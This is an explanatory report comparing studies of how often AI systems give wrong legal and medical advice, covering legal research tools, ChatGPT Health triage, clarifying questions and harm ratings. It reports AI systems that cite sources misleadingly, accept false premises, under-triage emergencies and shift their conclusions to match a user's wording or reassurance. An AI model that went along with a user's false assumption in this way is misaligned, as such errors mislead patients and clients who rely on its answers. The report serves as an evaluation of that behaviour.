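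How often a model's answers include a request for more information also depends on how people access the model. Most researchers use the developer interface, which lets a program send questions directly to the model, while the public uses the ChatGPT website or app. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to the same models both ways. Through the developer interface, about 77% of GPT-5.4's answers included a request for more information, but only 52% did on the website. For GPT-5.3 the pattern was reversed, at 54% and 76%. Benchmark scores obtained through the developer interface may therefore not reflect how a model behaves when patients use it.

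### One try per question

Most benchmarks count one answer per question, so the score does not show whether a model's errors are independent or always fall on the same questions. A model that is right 95% of the time on a single try will answer all five wordings of a question correctly about 77% of the time if its errors are independent, and 95% of the time if they always fall on the same questions.

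Asking a model the same question again will often expose a wrong answer if its errors are independent, because the second answer is likely to differ. If the model gets the same questions wrong each time, the second answer will repeat the mistake, and the user will probably trust it more.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency on simple everyday tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 86%. All five scored 100% when repeated failures did not count against them, so they could solve the problems but did not always do so.

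These figures are not error rates for medical or legal advice, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong. In addition, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters less for a typed question than for a photograph of a rash or a court letter. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that on HealthBench, which is a closer comparison, the worst-case performance of 2025's models was about a third below their average.

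Pu and colleagues asked each of their 50 questions three times in every setting. On average, two GPT-5.3 answers to the same question shared about 65% of the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts mentioned in either answer. This is not an error rate, because two different answers can both be sound. Benchmark scores usually don't show such variation, even when the researchers have the data. Nie and colleagues had each model answer every HealthBench Professional question eight times and averaged the results, which makes the score more stable but doesn't show how much the eight answers differed.

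## Expert checks of answers to legal questions

A program can score a multiple-choice exam, but the answer to a legal research question is several paragraphs long with citations, so someone who knows the law has to read both the answer and the cases it cites. This is slow, and researchers have usually checked answers to a few hundred questions at most. They have found errors more often than you would expect from exam scores of 95%, though the rate depends heavily on which questions they asked and what they counted as an error.

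### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested claims such as LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations. In spring 2024 they put 202 questions to three commercial tools that use retrieval. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's own lawyers. The researchers also asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not favour ones the tools got wrong.

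Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some of them from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 concerned points where courts disagree or the law had changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's solar panels.

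The researchers called an answer "incorrect" if it contained any false information, even one sentence in a long and otherwise useful answer. They called it "misgrounded" if it was correct but cited a source that did not support it or did not apply. They counted both kinds of answer as hallucinations. They graded an answer as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main points.

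| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 175 words |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both had a hallucination rate of 17%, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low only because it so often failed to give a complete answer. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's were hallucinations, compared with roughly 45% for each of the other two tools, both from Thomson Reuters.

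Grading legal answers involves judgement. A fourth reader regraded 48 answers without seeing the original grades and agreed with 85% of them. With 202 questions, each rate also has a margin of error of five to seven points. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between Lexis+ AI and the Westlaw tool.

The two tools also tended to make errors at different steps. Poor search results contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. The Westlaw tool more often found relevant documents but misinterpreted them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers, so better search alone would have improved it less than Lexis+ AI.

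### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into cases and statutes. This was a fair complaint about the comparison, but the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It then granted access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

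Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told Artificial Lawyer that the company's own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the study found, but he gave no figure. Even so, LexisNexis (2024) promoted the study's finding that its rival's tool, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated "more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI" when it did answer.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied to the Westlaw results for Thomson Reuters, saying that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford result was worse because the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

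The Stanford questions were harder than average. Magesh and colleagues accept that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use, which only the companies could measure because only they see what customers ask. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the advertising implied. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions and less accurate on the kinds that lawyers ask in practice, so trick questions do not explain the poor results. Dahn's reply included neither the company's questions nor its grades, so outsiders cannot check the 90% figure.

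Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, wrote that customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions, which at 90% accuracy would mean about 150,000 inaccurate answers. He argued that most errors do little harm because a lawyer will notice when a wrongly cited case does not fit or when a paragraph contradicts the rest of the answer. He wrote that answers are rarely wrong throughout, but that reading the cited sources does not always expose the ones that are. He concluded that even with a 1% error rate, lawyers would have to check every answer. That is sensible advice for lawyers, but members of the public may not be able to follow it.

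The products have changed since these tests. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just as the researchers finished testing the old one, and said it addressed many of the problems. The Westlaw tool appears to have run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The rates of 17% and 33% therefore don't show how reliable the same companies' products are in late 2026. The kinds of error will probably change more slowly than the rates, because they come from how law works as much as from the models.

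### Why a real citation is not enough

An invented case is the easiest legal error to catch, because a search for it finds nothing, but most of the errors Magesh and colleagues describe involved real cases. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, argue that checking whether a source exists and is on topic misses much of the problem, because the source also has to apply in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date, carry the authority the answer gives it, and support the specific point.

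They give the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A chatbot could say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A), a real rule that does set a 30-day deadline for appeals. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who asked on day 40 and trusted the answer might give up an appeal they still had time to file.

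Taranukhin and Shwartz list eight kinds of failure. The first seven examples in the table come from the Stanford researchers' tests, and the last is an illustration.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The source does not exist | The Westlaw tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that is not there |
| The source does not support the point | The Westlaw tool cited a Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court decided |
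| The source has less authority than the answer implies | Lexis+ AI called a question unsettled because older rulings by lower courts differed from a newer, binding one |
| The law comes from the wrong place or court | Lexis+ AI answered a question about bankruptcy deadlines with a case about tax court deadlines |
| The law is out of date | Lexis+ AI presented a rule on vehicle searches as current and cited the very case that had overturned it |
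| The rule belongs to another stage of a case | Lexis+ AI gave a trial court's test for awarding lawyers' fees as the test on appeal |
| The answer accepts a false premise | Ask Practical Law AI did not correct a user who was wrong about Justice Ginsburg's vote on same-sex marriage |
| The answer is more confident than the facts allow | A chatbot gives an appeal deadline without asking who the other party is |

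Retrieval does not reliably prevent these errors. A decision's text stays the same after a later court overrules it, so a search that matches wording will still find it. Legal databases flag such cases with warnings, but a flag helps only if the system uses it properly. Magesh and colleagues saw the Westlaw tool state rules from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the system wrote the sentence first and then left out any citation with a warning flag. If so, the safeguard made things worse, because the lawyer saw the outdated rule but not the citation that would have led to the warning.

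Refusing to answer avoids false statements but withholds answers that the law clearly supports. In the appeal example, a good answer would give the 60-day limit and explain that it applies because the other party is a federal agency. To test their categories, Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 sample answers by hand and graded 42 pairs of claims and sources. Their default answers all cited real, relevant sources but often failed in other ways. Because they designed the answers to fail this way, the exercise shows that graders can tell these faults apart, but it doesn't measure how often the faults occur in a language model's answers.

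### Legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers

Unlike the Stanford study, *VLAIR* (2025), by the American testing company Vals AI, shows how lawyers did on the same questions as the AI products. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm had two weeks to answer the same questions with any research tool that did not use generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without being told who or what had produced them. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%.

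The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. Alexi gives the lawyers' accuracy as 71% in a press release about its own result. On sources, the legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT. A subscription to a legal database therefore seems to have improved the citations more than the answers.

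These are average scores with partial credit, so an accuracy of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. Partial credit also affects the comparison with the lawyers, whose shorter answers left out some of the points in the reference answers but received fewer scores of zero than those of the AI products. A client might well prefer a short answer that is correct but incomplete to a fuller one that is more likely to fail completely.

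The size of the AI products' lead is also unclear. Vals AI reports that the products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers' margin was nine points where they won. Those figures imply an overall lead of about 21 points, but the overall scores differ by only five to nine. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way.

The bigger problem is that all the market leaders were absent, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Thomson Reuters had entered its CoCounsel assistant in an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark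 Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A company has more reason to withdraw after a bad result than after a good one, so the published scores probably make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

The questions stated which jurisdiction's law to search, which made the task somewhat easier by removing a common source of error. On the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT did no worse. Still, the comparison is reasonable evidence that by mid-2025 an ordinary chatbot with web search could answer clearly worded research questions about as well as a practising lawyer working without AI.

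### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Magesh and colleagues thought this partly explained the Westlaw tool's high error rate, since its answers were 60% longer than those of Lexis+ AI. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) measured errors both per claim and per answer, which makes it possible to test this idea.

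The University of Luxembourg researchers examined eight systems. Each paired one of four language models with a search method that matched either keywords or meaning. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4 and two smaller ones that anyone can download. The 317 questions were either in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, or in French about Luxembourg's civil code. Software divided each answer into single factual claims and counted a claim as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor the retrieved passages supported it.

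GPT-5 with keyword search did best overall, making at least one unsupported claim in 8.3% of its answers on the civil code and 20.1% on the GDPR. The worst systems, both using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 45.8% and 48.3%. GPT-5's rate on the GDPR rose to 36.2% when it used search by meaning instead of keyword search.

GPT-5's answers on the GDPR contained 17.9 claims on average, and only 1.5% of the claims were unsupported. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with *m* claims contains at least one is

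1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*

With *p* = 0.015 and *m* = 17.9, this comes to about 24%. The actual figure was slightly lower because errors tended to occur in the same answers. Of the 30 faulty answers, 15 had one unsupported claim and 15 had two or more.

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims | Answers with an error, if independent | Answers with an error, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
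| GPT-5, keyword search | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| GPT-5, keyword search | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4, search by meaning | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, search by meaning | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |

GPT-5 was almost as accurate per claim on the GDPR as on the civil code. Its GDPR answers failed more than twice as often mainly because they were more than twice as long. On the GDPR, GPT-4 made twice as many errors per claim as GPT-5, but its answers were shorter, so the same share failed. A company could therefore reduce its error rate per answer by making the answers shorter, but they would cover less. GPT-5's longer answers covered 78% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 63% for GPT-4's.

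These rates are less precise than their decimal places imply, because software rather than an expert graded the eight systems' answers. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) had one legal expert check the questions, which GPT-4 had written, and label a sample of claims to test the software. On the GDPR, the software failed to recognise about a quarter of the claims that the source supported. It found only one of the seven claims that contradicted the source and wrongly flagged about 37 others as contradictions.

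The Luxembourg rates are also not evidence of progress since the Stanford study, because a model could pass the Luxembourg test by faithfully repeating a retrieved passage, even if the passage did not apply to the question. The Stanford graders would have failed that answer.

The ranking of the best systems changed when Das and colleagues tested them on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. GPT-5 with keyword search now made an unsupported claim in 22.5% of answers on the GDPR and 33.8% on the civil code. GPT-4 with search by meaning did best, at 4.2% and 8.5%.

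### Questions that assume something false

A false-premise question assumes something untrue, and a good answer has to correct the assumption first. One of the Luxembourg questions was how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the systems answered as if it did. Retrieval may encourage this mistake, because a search returns relevant GDPR passages on assessments and safeguards but no passage that rules out the registry.

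The original benchmark had only 13 questions of this kind, and GPT-5 with keyword search made no unsupported claims in answering them. The outside expert wrote many more, including 26 about the GDPR. The same system made an unsupported claim in 30.8% of its answers to those 26, twice its rate on general questions about that law. Across the systems tested, the rate on these 26 questions ranged from 11.5% to 53.9%.

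This seems to conflict with the Stanford study, where the tools did best on questions with false premises. Part of the difference comes from the grading. Magesh and colleagues gave credit to a tool that declined to answer and said it had found no relevant sources, but only on these questions. The idea of stealing sunlight is also easier to reject than that of a public registry, which European lawmakers could plausibly have required. People without legal training are more likely to ask questions that contain plausible mistakes. A tenant who asks how to use a right that does not exist needs to be told so, and would find it hard to notice if the answer left this out.

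### A public defenders' office

Public defenders in the United States represent people charged with crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. They have heavy caseloads, and faster research could help them a great deal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender. Experienced defenders gave a small set of relevant briefs to NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, and asked it 100 questions. They found issues with 66% of the answers.

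This rate is so much higher than the others partly because the defenders counted more things as faults. These included invented citations and misdescribed sources, but also missing an important legal distinction, leaving something out, and being too long or off the point. An answer could therefore contain no false statements and still count towards the 66%. But the defenders were judging whether they could use the answers in their work, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know than a count of false statements.

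The office decided not to rely on generated answers. It also rejected a search tool for court decisions, because such a tool could return cases that were no longer good law. Stammbach and colleagues cite an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. Commercial databases track reversals, but the office had no reliable way to detect them automatically.

Instead, the researchers built a search tool for 2,896 of the office's own appeal briefs, along with internal guidance and public directives. A language model summarises each brief so that defenders can decide whether to open it, but it does not write arguments or supply citations. Of the passages defenders rated, they judged 66% relevant. Even this narrower task remains difficult. In a public version of the test, the best of eight search models, used without further training, placed only 37% of the relevant passages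 among its first five results. A language model that wrote an answer from those five results would have lacked most of the relevant passages.

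## Expert checks of answers to medical questions

Checking medical advice requires judging what a particular patient should do next, which good doctors often disagree about, whereas a lawyer can check much of a legal answer by reading the cases it cites. Researchers usually have several doctors settle the reference answers before testing a model. Recent studies of this kind have found error rates from about 3% to more than half, and much of the spread comes from how the researchers chose questions and counted errors.

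### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Triage means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and under-triage means advising less urgency than the case requires. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health product on triage within weeks of its launch. Most of them work at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group.

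The researchers wrote 30 scenarios across 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. For each of these 60 cases, they varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether a barrier such as lack of insurance made care hard to get. This made 16 combinations per case and produced 960 responses in total.

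Three physicians, all authors of the paper, used clinical guidelines to place each case on a four-level scale, and ChatGPT Health had to choose one of the same levels. In half of the cases the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. In the other half they accepted only one, with these results:

| Correct advice | Cases | Responses | ChatGPT Health correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
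| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

News headlines focused on ChatGPT Health's responses to emergencies. In 33 of those 64 responses (52%), it under-triaged the patient, advising them to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses came from only four cases, which covered two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood.

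Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health recognised mildly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of trouble, but noted that the patient was still speaking in full sentences and advised against treating the case as an emergency. Ramaswamy said it seemed to be "waiting for the emergency to become undeniable", according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*.

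The product did much better on textbook emergencies. In a supplementary test on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the case. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses emergencies in daily use, because the researchers picked the conditions. Healthcare Brew (2026) was therefore too broad when it reported that the product under-triaged 52% of all cases that clinicians thought needed emergency attention.

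ChatGPT Health also advised too much care in 65% of the responses about patients who could have stayed at home. This error is less dangerous because it mostly recommended a scheduled appointment and never the emergency department. It could still lead to a lot of unnecessary visits if many people followed the advice.

The researchers were more worried about the banner that links users to the US suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the case also included normal blood test results. It appeared in only four of 14 suicide-related cases. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had one.

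### Whether the finding stands

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said it did not reflect how ChatGPT Health is meant to work, Digital Health Insights reported. OpenAI designed the product for conversations in which users add detail through follow-up questions. The Mount Sinai researchers replied that their cases were clearer and more complete than what real users write, so ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better in practice. But a good follow-up question can bring out the fact that makes a case an emergency.

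Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed critique, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. One of them, Enrico Coiera, had criticised the Indian study of Watson and breast cancer. The group objected that the Mount Sinai prompt demanded a single letter from A to D, ruled out clarifying questions and told the product to use only the information in the message. They tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on one basic version of each of the 60 cases, in four formats.

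| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it, answer by letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free answers produced more under-triage than letter answers, the opposite of what we would expect if the demand for a letter had caused the problem. Much of this comes from the scale, which has no level for same-day care. Every under-triaged free answer to the rewritten cases was counted as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, although the models were telling patients to get care the same day. For ketoacidosis without test results, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings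 were high or they couldn't check. A physician reviewed two of the under-triaged answers and rated both as safe.

The same physician doubted that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. One doctor's opinion does not overturn the judgement of the three who set the reference answers, but 28 of the 33 errors count as errors only if that judgement is right.

The critique has weaknesses too. Fraile Navarro and his colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. They point out that it under-triaged only one of the basic versions of the four emergency cases, but this was partly luck. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for only one of the 16 versions of the asthma case without test results, and that one happened to be the basic version.

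The paper also withdraws an earlier draft's claim that natural questions rescue the models' performance. In the smaller set of cases used for that draft, the format had the opposite effect. Three of five models recommended emergency care for asthma in all 25 of their free-text answers, but chose the letter for emergency care at most six times in 25.

The Mount Sinai test shows that in early 2026, when ChatGPT Health had to pick a level of urgency, it usually told an asthma patient whose inhaler was giving no relief to see a doctor within a day or two. The test does not show that ChatGPT Health missed half of all emergencies. The finding about the suicide banner is harder to dismiss, because a crisis warning should appear whatever answer format the user asks for.

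A newer study gives a better idea of how often chatbots under-triage when they can answer freely. In July 2026 Xiao, Liao and colleagues, in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their public websites. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, on a scale that included same-day care. On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% is only four answers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

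Neither study compared the chatbots with what patients would have done without them. Girish Nadkarni, senior author of the Mount Sinai paper, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to care is limited. Someone with no doctor to call might have stayed at home with the asthma attack. Advice to see a doctor within 48 hours would then be an improvement, but still not good enough.

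### Whether models ask before they advise

OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT Health depends on the model asking for information it lacks. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-BENCH*, tested whether models do this, using 500 cases based on medical dialogues and patients' written questions. The model receives each patient's story in up to three stages. At each stage it can ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care, and only one of these counts as correct.

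If someone writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", the right response is to ask for more information. If the person then reports weakness on one side of the body, the model should recommend emergency care, but if they skipped a meal and soon felt better, self-care may be enough.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 269 stages that they had kept back for the purpose. Their main score first rates each of the four actions with

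F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For each action, precision is the share of the model's recommendations that were right, and recall is the share of the stages needing that action where the model recommended it. The final score is the average over the four actions. It ranged from 31.2 to 50.4 out of 100 when the models saw only the patient's words. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented helped 10 of the 11 models and raised the range to 46.9 to 63.4.

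When the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. On a subset of the cases, with the instruction, they chose the right action 58.4% of the time across all stages and 73.9% at the last stage, when the patient had disclosed everything.

Models also erred in opposite directions. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in only 9.8% of the stages that needed it, but it recommended seeing a professional in 56.9% of the stages where this was premature or unnecessary. Gemini Pro recommended a professional in only 14.6% of those stages, but failed to do so in 63.7% of the stages where the patient needed one.

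The 33.5% figure may be somewhat harsh, because an answer that mixes advice with questions can count as advice and so as an error. ChatGPT-5.5 answered the question about dizziness by telling the user to sit down, listing the signs that call for an ambulance, and then asking several questions. Hua and colleagues think a dizzy person would struggle to find the next step in this answer, which is fair, but many doctors would also want the emergency signs near the top.

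The reference answers are also less authoritative than Mount Sinai's. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and their correct actions, a doctoral student in public health checked the ones it had flagged, and a medical trainee handled those that needed clinical judgement. GPT-5.5 also classified the models' answers. One human reviewer agreed with 85% of a sample of its classifications, and another agreed with 95%. These problems make the figure approximate, but they probably don't account for most of the failures to ask. Nie and colleagues also found that gathering information was the models' weakest skill on OpenAI's harder health benchmark. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the family physician Lin concluded from other evidence, including the Mount Sinai test, that chatbots need to get much better at asking the right questions.

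### Harm in specialist consultations

Family doctors and other generalists often write to a specialist for advice about a patient. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from such requests at Stanford Health Care, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed some details to keep the patients anonymous. Jonathan Chen, one of the senior authors, had wanted evidence that Watson's invented training patients resembled real ones.

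For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, for a total of 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated every action from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or lower is an error of commission, and leaving out one rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. This method avoids the main weakness of the Watson agreement studies, which assumed that whatever the treating doctor did was right.

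In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab, with unstable blood pressure and a bluish tinge to her skin, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving her drugs to prevent another reaction and then going ahead with the infusion at a slower rate.

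Advice from 24 systems could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Four medical products that use retrieval had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers also scored a hypothetical adviser who recommends nothing, which could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. By this measure, even the worst system was better than no advice, but its rate of potential severe harm was only about a third lower.

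Missing recommendations are harder to notice than dangerous ones, which a reader can spot if they know enough. Still, some of these omissions are less serious than they sound. The grading software often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 American generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher with AI, but lower than many of the models did alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left out good recommendations it gave them. Their plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4's advice if they had added all of its recommendations to their own.

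This is good evidence that language models can help generalists write more complete plans, but the comparison with doctors working alone probably makes the models look better than they are. Eight language models had suggested the actions on the list, so a doctor would have earned no credit for a sensible step that none of them had suggested. The scoring also favours models because, as on HealthBench Professional, it rewards answers that cover everything. The doctors wrote plans for cases on a screen, so the study cannot show whether patients would have done better.

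### Five chatbots and misinformation

In a study published in BMJ Open in April 2026, Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok ten questions on each of five topics. Two experts rated 19.6% of the answers highly problematic and another 30% somewhat problematic, according to HealthDay (2026).

The researchers picked topics on which misinformation is common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that they used an adversarial framework to put "strain" on the models. The chatbots did better on closed questions than on open-ended ones. The publisher, BMJ Group, headlined its press release *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. The headline doesn't mention that the researchers had set out to make the questions difficult.

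Because the questions were adversarial, the result does not mean that a fifth of ordinary health answers are highly problematic. Adversarial testing is still a good way to find weaknesses, and people who have seen a false claim about vaccines may well ask a chatbot leading questions about it. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that Draelos and colleagues put 222 patient questions to four models and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe, depending on the model. These rates may be lower partly because the standard was different, since an inaccurate or incomplete answer can be problematic without being unsafe.

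Tiller's team also tested the chatbots in February 2025, 14 months before publication. The results are a fair record of what people were reading then, but they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### How wording and the asker's role change advice

People rarely ask health questions in neutral terms. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much the wording affects models' answers, using 6,614 pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?". They gave eight models the same summaries of clinical trials for both questions in a pair.

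Answers to questions with opposite wording reached the same conclusion about the evidence in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. Opposite wording therefore raised disagreement from about 24% to 28%. Another language model judged the conclusions and could label them uncertain, so not every disagreement was a direct contradiction.

The effect grew in longer conversations, where the user mentioned a friend's good or bad experience and then announced a decision. In these conversations, opposite wording lowered agreement from 78.4% to 70.7%. Plain and technical language gave similar results, so someone who doesn't know the medical terms may not be at a disadvantage if the model has the right documents. In ordinary use, though, a vague question could make a search return the wrong documents.

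Reassurance from others also affected ChatGPT Health in the Mount Sinai test. In cases where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, it changed its recommendation in 13.3% of responses when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% otherwise. Only slightly more than half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and most of the advice stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the study was too small to rule one out.

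*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 41 models on mental health questions, found that the asker's role had a much larger effect. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, one from a clinician describing a patient, one from a caregiver describing a loved one, and one from the patient. Across 35,055 answers, the models suggested consulting a professional in 95% of answers to caregivers and patients and in 66% of answers to clinicians, which is reasonable because clinicians are professionals themselves.

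The models also mentioned different treatments depending on who was asking. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what to recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of who is asking, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's version described symptoms in casual, misspelled sentences. When patients asked specifically about medication, the models recommended the drug in 79% of answers, so they usually recognised the disorder but left the drug out of their general advice.

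Flathers and colleagues set no reference answers because experts disagree about many of these treatments. Caution is defensible with a patient who has not had a diagnosis, and the drug requires a prescription anyway. But a patient who never hears that an approved drug exists cannot ask a doctor about it. Researchers who test a model with questions in a doctor's style may overestimate how much it tells patients.

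### Why error rates differ so much

The studies differ in what they asked and in what they counted as an error:

| Study | Questions | What counts as an error | Systems and date | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Four written emergency cases, 16 variations each | Advising less than emergency care | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | 52% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 50 high-risk respiratory questions | Under-triage in a free answer | Three chatbots, July 2026 | 8% to 22% |
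| Hua and colleagues | 74 stages where the patient had said too little | Not asking for more information | 11 models with a short instruction, 2026 | 66.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cases based on real requests to specialists | Potential for severe harm | 24 systems, 2026 | 2.9% to 24.6% |
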